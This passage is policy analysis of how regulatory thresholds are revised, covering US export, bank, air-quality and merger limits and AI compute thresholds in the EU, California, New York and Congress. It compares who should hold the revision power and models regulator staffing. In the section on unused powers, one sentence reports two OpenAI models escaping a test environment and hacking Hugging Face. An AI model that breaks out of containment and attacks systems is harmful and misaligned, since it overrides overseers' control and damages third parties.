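The evidence indicates that the higher threshold delayed closer scrutiny and probably left the bank weaker, but the bank might well have failed anyway. Congress openly voted for the change, so it was not baseline creep in the strict sense. The way supervisors applied it was closer to baseline creep. According to Davis Polk's account, they believed they should treat banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets like much smaller ones, and the firm suggests the supervisors may have misunderstood the law.

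### Air-quality standards

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common pollutants in outdoor air. The limits must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the agency must review them every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these limits.

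For three important pollutants, the agency has made these decisions:

| Pollutant | First value | Later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, yearly average | 15 micrograms per cubic metre (1997) | Kept in 2006, cut to 12 in 2012, kept in 2020, cut to 9 in 2024 |
| Ozone, eight-hour average | 0.08 parts per million (1997) | Cut to 0.075 in 2008 and 0.070 in 2015, kept in 2020 |
| Lead | 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre (1978) | Cut to 0.15 in 2008, kept in 2016 |

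The agency did not raise any of these limits in the reviews listed. Average concentrations of fine particles in the United States have fallen by more than a third since 2000, although rules for vehicles and power stations also contributed.

The health test can also lead to a looser limit. In 1979 the agency raised the hourly limit from 0.08 parts per million, which applied to a group of pollutants that includes ozone, to 0.12 for ozone alone. Since then, the evidence has mostly supported tighter limits, because larger and better studies have found harm at lower concentrations.

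The timetable and the scientific advice do not guarantee that a limit will change. The lead limit stayed the same for 30 years despite the five-year rule. In 2006 the agency kept the yearly limit for fine particles at 15 although its scientific committee had recommended 13 to 14, and a federal court sent the decision back in 2009. Officials can also try to undo a tighter standard without a new review. In November 2025 the agency asked a federal court to strike down its own 2024 limit for fine particles, arguing that the previous administration had adopted it unlawfully.

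### Merger-notification thresholds

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the government before large mergers and wait while officials check whether the deal would harm competition. The original threshold of $15 million stayed in place for almost 25 years. Because prices roughly tripled in that time, the law came to cover smaller and smaller deals in real terms.

In 2000 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million from the following year, which did little more than make up for inflation. It also wrote a formula into the law. Since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted the number every year:

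threshold = $50 million × current gross national product ÷ gross national product in fiscal year 2003

Gross national product is the total income of a country's residents and companies. The adjusted threshold was $53.1 million in 2005 and $133.9 million in 2026. It has fallen twice, from $65.2 million to $63.4 million in 2010 and from $94 million to $92 million in 2021, each time after a recession. The commission does not have to argue for a new figure, so companies have little reason to lobby over it. Each adjustment starts from the same base year, so rounding or a mistake in one year does not carry over into the next.

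The formula carries the starting value forward even if it was badly chosen. Notifications fell from about 4,900 in fiscal year 2000 to about 1,200 in 2002, partly because a recession reduced the number of mergers. The economist Thomas Wollmann found in 2019 that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors of that size rose sharply. The rise to $50 million may therefore have let harmful deals through, even though it roughly matched inflation.

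### What separates the four cases

The four limits differ in what officials must show before a revision, in the baseline for comparison and in who pays for a mistake:

| Limit | What officials must show | Baseline | Who pays if it is too loose | Who pays if it is too strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer exports | Availability, military uses and security impact, in a report to Congress | The previous limit | The public, through greater military risk | Computer makers |
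| Bank supervision | Nothing, since Congress may choose any figure | None in law | The deposit insurance fund, which banks finance, and depositors | Mid-sized banks |
| Air quality | That the limit protects health, whatever it costs | The original health purpose | People who breathe polluted air | Polluting companies and their customers |
| Merger notification | Nothing beyond arithmetic | The economy of 2003 | Customers of the merged companies | Merging companies, through fees and delay |

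In every case, a limit that is too strict immediately costs particular companies money, while most of the harm from a limit that is too loose falls later on a larger group. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to lobby than the public does. But this pattern holds for all four limits, so it cannot explain why air-quality standards became tighter while the bank threshold and the export limit rose.

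The test for revising a limit is a more promising explanation. Under the Clean Air Act, a company cannot win a higher limit by showing that compliance is expensive, which is usually its best argument. But a test has little force if officials can skip part of it. The export law's test is also demanding, yet Presidents raised the limit after reports that neglected two of the three subjects.

Whether a limit loosens probably also depends on the baseline used in each review. Officials who reviewed the limit for fine particles in 2024 had to decide which concentration protects health, just as officials had in 1997. Officials who raised the export limit in 2002 had to discuss only computers between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS, and could do so without considering that the limit had been 7,000 six years earlier.

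Another explanation is that faster computers pushed the export limit up, while new medical studies pushed the pollution limits down. The two kinds of limit might therefore have moved in opposite directions even under identical procedures. Larger training runs are a reason to raise an AI threshold, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

These cases cannot show how often revisable limits loosen. If two limits in a random sample of four had loosened, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 93%. These four are not a random sample, and all are American. The bank threshold is well known because a large bank failed, and few people would study a similar change that had no visible consequences.

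The air-quality standards disprove the claim that revisable limits always loosen. But the export limit shows that loosening is a realistic worry, because officials raised it repeatedly without the security analysis that the law required.

### Telling recalibration from creep

A single revision rarely reveals whether officials are recalibrating a limit or letting it creep. Each rise in the export limit could pass for an ordinary update. Three questions help to tell the difference:

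1. What was the limit originally supposed to achieve?
2. How far has it moved since its first value, and how much of that movement does the purpose explain?
3. Would the evidence that officials gathered also have justified a move in the other direction, if it had turned out differently?

The second question can sometimes be answered with a simple ratio:

unexplained change = total change in the limit ÷ change that the purpose calls for

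A result near 1 fits recalibration. A result well above 1 means that the limit has risen further than its purpose explains, and a result below 1 means that the rule has become stricter. The ratio can be applied to the bank and merger thresholds, and to a possible rise in the EU's compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026:

| Limit | Assumed purpose | Total change | Change called for | Unexplained change |
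|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank threshold, 2010–2018 | Cover banks of the same size relative to the economy | 5-fold rise | 1.4-fold rise | 3.6 |
| Merger threshold, 1976–2026 | Cover deals of the same value after inflation | 8.9-fold rise | 5.7-fold rise | 1.6 |
| Merger threshold, 1976–2026 | Cover deals of the same size relative to the economy | 8.9-fold rise | 16-fold rise | 0.6 |
| EU threshold, if raised to 10^26 | Keep pace with the largest known training run | 10-fold rise | 10-fold rise | 1 |
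| EU threshold, if raised to 10^26 | Cover models of the same capability | 10-fold rise | 22.6-fold fall | 226 |

The last row assumes that the compute needed for a given capability has halved every eight months since December 2023. Whether the merger threshold has become looser or stricter since 1976 depends on its purpose, and purpose matters far more in the EU example. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would exactly recalibrate it if it is meant to be relative, but drastically loosen it if it is meant to be absolute. Officials therefore have to state the purpose before they calculate the ratio. Otherwise, they can pick whichever purpose makes their preferred number look neutral.

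Congress knew it was raising the bank threshold fivefold, so a large increase is not proof of creep. The export limit is a better example, because each report to Congress justified only the latest change.

The third question identifies one-sided reviews, in which the evidence can move a limit in only one direction. Evidence that foreign companies sell fast computers can support a higher export limit, but its absence only supports leaving the limit alone. Evidence about military uses could have justified a lower limit, but the reports neglected it. The merger formula is not one-sided, because it has lowered the threshold twice. Neither is the health test for air quality, under which the EPA has both raised and lowered limits.

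The same question applies to reviews of AI compute thresholds. A growing number of models and a shortage of staff are reasons to raise a threshold, so a review that considered only these could hardly recommend lowering it. To allow for a change in either direction, reviewers would also have to test models below the threshold for dangerous abilities and be prepared to lower it if they found any. A review that looked only for new dangers would be one-sided too, because it could not show that the covered models are safer than legislators had feared.

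## Who should have the power to change a threshold

Governments have left decisions about changing thresholds to legislatures, ministers, agencies and, in one case, a formula. AI companies decide when to change their own capability thresholds. No AI law yet lets an independent expert body decide. In the short history of compute thresholds, officials who could change them have mostly not done so.

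### Arrangements in force, rejected and withdrawn

| Arrangement | Who can change the compute threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | In force, power unused |
| US Executive Order 14110 | The Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | A state agency | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | In force |
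| New York RAISE Act | The legislature | Applies from January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | The government, by presidential decree | In force |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Nobody, since the control followed the best open-weight model | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and then to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Heim and Koessler point out that the order gave no method for choosing a new number. Until the Secretary acted, the threshold was 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The general figure was still 10^26 when President Trump revoked the order, almost 15 months after President Biden signed it.

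SB 1047 would have let California's Government Operations Agency update two compute thresholds, one for original training and one for fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the updated definition had to reflect technological developments and apply to models that "pose a significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms". The second condition tied the thresholds to danger, which Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act does not do. If the agency had wanted to raise a threshold because too many companies had reached it, it would have had to show that the models it exempted were not dangerous.

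SB 53 gives officials much less power. Early drafts let California's Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation, but legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). In the same round of changes, they dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Under the final law, the Department of Technology must instead recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions, but only the legislature can adopt its proposals. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The department must consider technological developments, international standards and the views of interested groups, according to the Governor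 of California (2025).

New York's RAISE Act also sets the number in its statutory definition, so changing it requires an amendment. South Korea's parliament left the number to a presidential decree, which the science ministry drafts and the cabinet approves, so the government can change it without a parliamentary vote. The law's other conditions would still apply.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, restricted exports of the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted closed models less advanced than the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. If compute were the measure of how advanced a model is, and the best open-weight model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence, because a buyer could download something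 better. The control could therefore loosen without a decision by an official, but a company could also loosen it for its competitors' models by publishing the weights of a stronger one. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

### A possible federal override

Congress has not overridden the state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill (The Next Web, 2026). In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to displace some state rules. According to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), the framework has no legal force, so state laws continue to apply unless Congress acts.

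Two proposals would change this. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a June 2026 draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would stop states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

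According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce increase the thresholds for compute, revenue and expenditure by rule. The summary doesn't mention a power to lower them. If tests showed that smaller models were dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them, and the states might no longer be free to pass their own. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* describes a separate power in the bill to suspend or restrict frontier developers' models in an emergency. This could help with a dangerous model from a large company, but probably not with one from a company too small for the law to cover.

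### Powers that officials do not use

France asked the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold more than 22 months ago, and the threshold has not changed. The delegated-act procedure accounts for at most about a quarter of that delay.

The Commission may have had good reasons to wait. Its staff were preparing to enforce the Act from August 2026, and setting any new figure would have meant choosing openly between covering the newest models and covering all dangerous ones. Developers also value a stable number, and Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. A higher threshold also became harder to defend shortly before enforcement began, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Stan calls the incident the first documented case of its kind.

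The Commission may also never have considered the question. It has published no decision to keep the number, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did so deliberately or through neglect. A legislature that wants officials to consider revising a threshold therefore has to require a decision as well as grant the power to revise.

When the executive branch can change a threshold, it sometimes does so often. American presidents repeatedly raised the export limit on computers, partly because computer makers needed a licence for each sale above it and kept asking for relief. AI companies have had less reason to press the European Commission, which could not fine them under the general-purpose AI rules until August 2026. Pressure for a higher threshold could grow as enforcement makes the duties more expensive to ignore.

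### Five possible holders of the power

| Holder | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Exposure to lobbying | Chance that nothing is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A year or more | Low without advice | Strong, through elections | High, but partly public | High |
| Executive agency | Months | Good if well staffed | Indirect, through ministers and courts | High and less visible | High without a deadline |
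| Independent expert body | Weeks or months | Best | Weak | Moderate, mainly through members' ties to companies | Low if it must report |
| Automatic formula | Immediate | Only that of its authors | Rests with whoever adopted it | High during drafting, low afterwards | Almost none |
| Developer | Immediate | Best for its own model | Weak | Complete, since it is the interested party | Low when a threshold becomes inconvenient |

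These are general tendencies, and the details of a law can change them.

Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, but they work slowly. Almost 20 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 and the signing of SB 53 in September 2025. Under SB 53, even a smooth revision takes about a year. If the Department of Technology recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and legislators adopt it that autumn, it will normally apply from 1 January 2028. By then the largest training runs could be 2.3 to 5 times larger, judging by the growth of known runs and Epoch AI's longer trend.

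Legislators are also easy to pressure from outside. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee's bill on frontier models lost most of its substance after the White House intervened. The administration had threatened to withhold federal money, including broadband funding, from states whose AI rules it considered too restrictive. But a legislature's concessions are recorded in amended bills and votes. The changes to SB 53, for instance, are easy to list because a committee had to explain them.

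An agency can act faster than a legislature and hire specialists. In the United States, Congress can also authorise an agency to issue "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public has commented on them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends considering this option because definitions in fast-moving fields can become useless, or even counterproductive, if regulators update them too slowly. But an agency also has its own interest in where the threshold is set. A higher threshold reduces its workload and pleases the companies it deals with, while the harm from a model it has stopped supervising may never be traced back to the decision.

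Executive rules can also be withdrawn as quickly as they are issued. The executive order and the Diffusion Rule both ended within months of a change of president, along with their provisions for revising thresholds. A power granted by statute, like the Commission's, is more durable.

Erben and colleagues favour an independent expert body, which could recognise a new training method or a misleading benchmark sooner than legislators could. The EU's scientific panel is an early form of such a body. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Office briefed both the AI Board and an advisory forum of companies and civil society groups on recent capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission is therefore gathering much of the evidence a threshold review would need, so a lack of information does not convincingly explain its inaction.

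The weakness of an expert body is that its members are unelected and not always neutral. Whether a 1% annual chance of a serious attack is acceptable is a political question, which experts cannot answer from their knowledge of how models work. Many of the best-qualified people have also worked for AI companies, received money from them or campaigned against them. Experts are better suited to choosing the number once a legislature has decided what the threshold is for.

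A formula updates the threshold automatically, and the United States has used one for merger notifications for two decades without annual lobbying. However, the drafters decide in advance whether the threshold will rise or fall. It rises if the formula is based on the largest training run and falls if it is based on algorithmic efficiency. Companies would therefore concentrate their lobbying on the drafting. Officials also need data for the formula, which is harder to get for undisclosed training runs than for national income.

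Developers know the most about their own models and can change a threshold overnight. But of those who could hold this power, only developers pay directly for the safeguards a threshold triggers. Anthropic's change to its threshold for AI research in February 2026 may have been sensible, but no outsider had to approve it. A developer's own threshold can usefully supplement the law, but if it replaces the law, the company decides when its own duties begin.

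A law can combine the strengths of these holders. The legislature could state the threshold's purpose and the range within which an agency may move it, experts could recommend a figure, and a formula could supply a default if the agency missed its deadline. This takes longer than leaving the decision to one holder, and each participant can blame another for a bad figure.

### Safeguards and what they cost

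The most basic safeguard is a duty to publish reasons that refer to a stated purpose. The reasons should compare the new number with both the original and the latest one, to guard against baseline creep, and should also be required when officials leave the number alone. Writing the reasons takes time and gives opponents material for a lawsuit, and officials may respond with vague wording that would fit any decision. The duty may also fail to restrain officials. According to the reports on computer exports, Presidents kept raising the limit even though auditors found the required analysis missing. A stricter law could prevent a revision from taking effect until an independent auditor had confirmed that the analysis was complete, but this would add several weeks or months to the process.

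Fixed review dates make officials less likely to forget the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. All the agencies surveyed said that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, and they were more likely to hold reviews when they had a clear interval to meet. The second finding is more informative because agencies have an interest in describing their reviews as useful.

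Setting a review date does not guarantee action. The American air limit for lead stayed the same for 30 years despite a rule requiring a review every five years. Reviews also take up scarce staff time. If each review took four officials three months, two a year would occupy the equivalent of two full-time employees, out of 36 in the EU's evaluation unit.

A law can also make loosening harder than tightening. For example, an agency might lower a compute threshold by interim final rule but have to consult the public and get an expert body's agreement before raising it. This counteracts companies' stronger incentive to lobby. The FRONTIER Act does the opposite, because its Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds.

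A rule that makes a threshold harder to loosen has to define loosening carefully. Better algorithms loosen an absolute compute threshold even if the number stays the same, and making the number harder to raise doesn't prevent this. Legislators could define loosening as any change that lets more capable models escape the duties, including one that happens because officials did nothing. Officials would then have to estimate algorithmic progress regularly, although published estimates differ widely. They would also have to treat changes in how developers count compute as changes to the threshold. Otherwise, they could loosen it by issuing new guidelines on counting.

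Independent advice has more influence if officials must answer it. The EU could require the Commission to publish the scientific panel's recommendation on the threshold and reply within, say, three months. The Commission could still disagree. But this requirement would delay urgent changes and give companies more reason to try to influence the panel's members.

A regulator with the power to designate individual models can deal with a dangerous model below the threshold without covering hundreds of harmless ones. The EU has this power, but California does not because legislators excluded models below the compute threshold when they narrowed SB 53, as the California State Assembly notes.

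The regulator has to find the right models itself. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) described the Commission as under-resourced for this work and warned that the Code of Practice could be marginal if the Commission did not classify models correctly. Individual decisions can also lead to disputes, since a designated company can ask why a competitor's similar model was not designated.

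### Whether a bias toward tightening locks in mistakes

Making a threshold harder to loosen protects the original number even if it was wrong. Legislators chose the first compute thresholds when they knew little about which models were dangerous. Heim and Koessler expect a threshold set as a precaution to rise as knowledge improves, so the harder procedure would obstruct the most likely correction. Until the threshold was raised, companies would pay for duties that protect nobody, and small developers would suffer most. Officials might also tighten a threshold hastily after a widely reported incident and then struggle to reverse the change.

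One reply is that the two kinds of mistake differ in how easily anyone can undo them. A regulator can lift an unnecessary duty, whereas a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The extra procedure is worth having if it prevents more harm than the delay costs:

chance that a proposed loosening is a mistake × chance that the procedure catches it × harm from the mistake > cost of the delay

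Suppose that a higher threshold would free 40 models from duties that cost €500,000 each per year. A procedure that delays the change by six months would cost their providers €10 million. If one proposal in ten is a mistake and the longer procedure catches half of these, its benefits exceed its cost when a mistake would cause more than €200 million in harm. If the duties cost only €50,000 per model, that break-even point falls to €20 million. A bias toward tightening is therefore easier to justify for reports and tests than for expensive safeguards, though lighter duties also prevent less harm.

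Nobody can measure these probabilities well, and they would vary by proposal. Legislators can limit the damage from a wrong guess by making quickly tightened thresholds temporary. A threshold lowered by interim rule might lapse after 18 months unless officials used evidence to confirm it through the ordinary procedure. This fits Heim and Koessler's view that regulators may base precautionary safeguards on compute but should be able to remove them later if they prove unnecessary. Rebuttal would also let individual providers escape a mistaken threshold sooner.

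The expiry date does not help if the first threshold was too low, because that threshold was not adopted by the quick procedure. Legislators could address this by allowing one ordinary revision in either direction after the first two years, and applying the stricter test for loosening only after that.

### Fifteen assessors and sixty models

Suppose that a regulator has 15 assessors and that 60 models exceed its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That is four models for each assessor, about the ratio that the EU's AI safety unit would reach in 2028 under Kumar and Manning's forecast if it hired nobody. A thorough assessment takes half a year of one person's work, so the regulator can complete 30 a year. Ten of the 60 models have a dangerous ability that only a thorough assessment would confirm:

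| Training compute | Models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 20 | 6 |
| 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 1 |
| 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 30 | 3 |

The regulator could also screen all 60 models with a quick test that takes a tenth as long. This would use three years of staff time and leave enough for 24 thorough assessments. Suppose that the test flags nine of the ten dangerous models and 15 harmless ones, which makes exactly 24. The main options then have these results:

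| Option | Models in the tier | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed but still under the duties | Dangerous models released from the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 and assess the largest models | 60 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Keep 10^25 and screen first | 60 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Raise to 5 × 10^25 | 30 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Raise to 10^26 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Raising the threshold saves money for the providers it releases, €15 million or €20 million a year if the duties cost €500,000 per model. But it also exempts three or four dangerous models from duties such as risk assessment and cybersecurity. It does not help the assessors find more of the dangerous models, because they could concentrate on the largest models anyway.

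A legislature would probably leave the threshold unchanged for at least a year. If the number of models grew by 40% a year, the regulator could assess only about a quarter of them after two years. But unlike the other holders of this power, a legislature can also pay for more staff. Fifteen more assessors at €150,000 each would cost €2.25 million a year, much less than providers would save from a higher threshold, and would let the regulator assess all 60 models thoroughly.

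The Commission's inaction suggests that an executive agency would probably put off the decision and quietly concentrate on the largest models. If companies and governments kept pressing, the agency would be tempted to raise the threshold to 10^26, which would cut its caseload from 60 to 20 and leave time for ten more assessments. It might use that time to look for dangerous models below the new threshold, but it would not be required to.

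An expert body has no backlog of its own to clear, so it would be more likely to recommend screening first. But if its advice were not binding, the agency could reply that it had no staff to spare for the quick tests.

If the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a formula that set the threshold at a tenth of that would raise it to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the caseload would happen to match the staff exactly. A formula that halved the threshold every eight months to follow algorithmic efficiency would instead lower it to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP within a year and add to the backlog. Neither formula includes the number of assessors or what they have found.

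If developers decided which models crossed a capability threshold, the outcome would depend on their honesty. Suppose that 10 of 60 models are dangerous and assessors can examine 30. If developers correctly declare seven of the dangerous models, the assessors confirm those seven and choose 23 of the remaining 53 at random, which finds about one more. If developers declare only three, the same method finds six or seven in total, no better than assessing the largest models.

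Safeguards would change the agency's decision most. Suppose the law's stated purpose is to supervise dangerous models, and the agency must publish evidence before it raises the threshold to 10^26. A shortage of staff would not count as evidence, so the agency would have to test some of the 40 models it wanted to exempt. If it chose ten at random and assessed them thoroughly, it would have a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four dangerous ones, and the work would take a third of its assessors' time for the year. Assessing 20 would raise the chance to 95% but take two thirds of their time.
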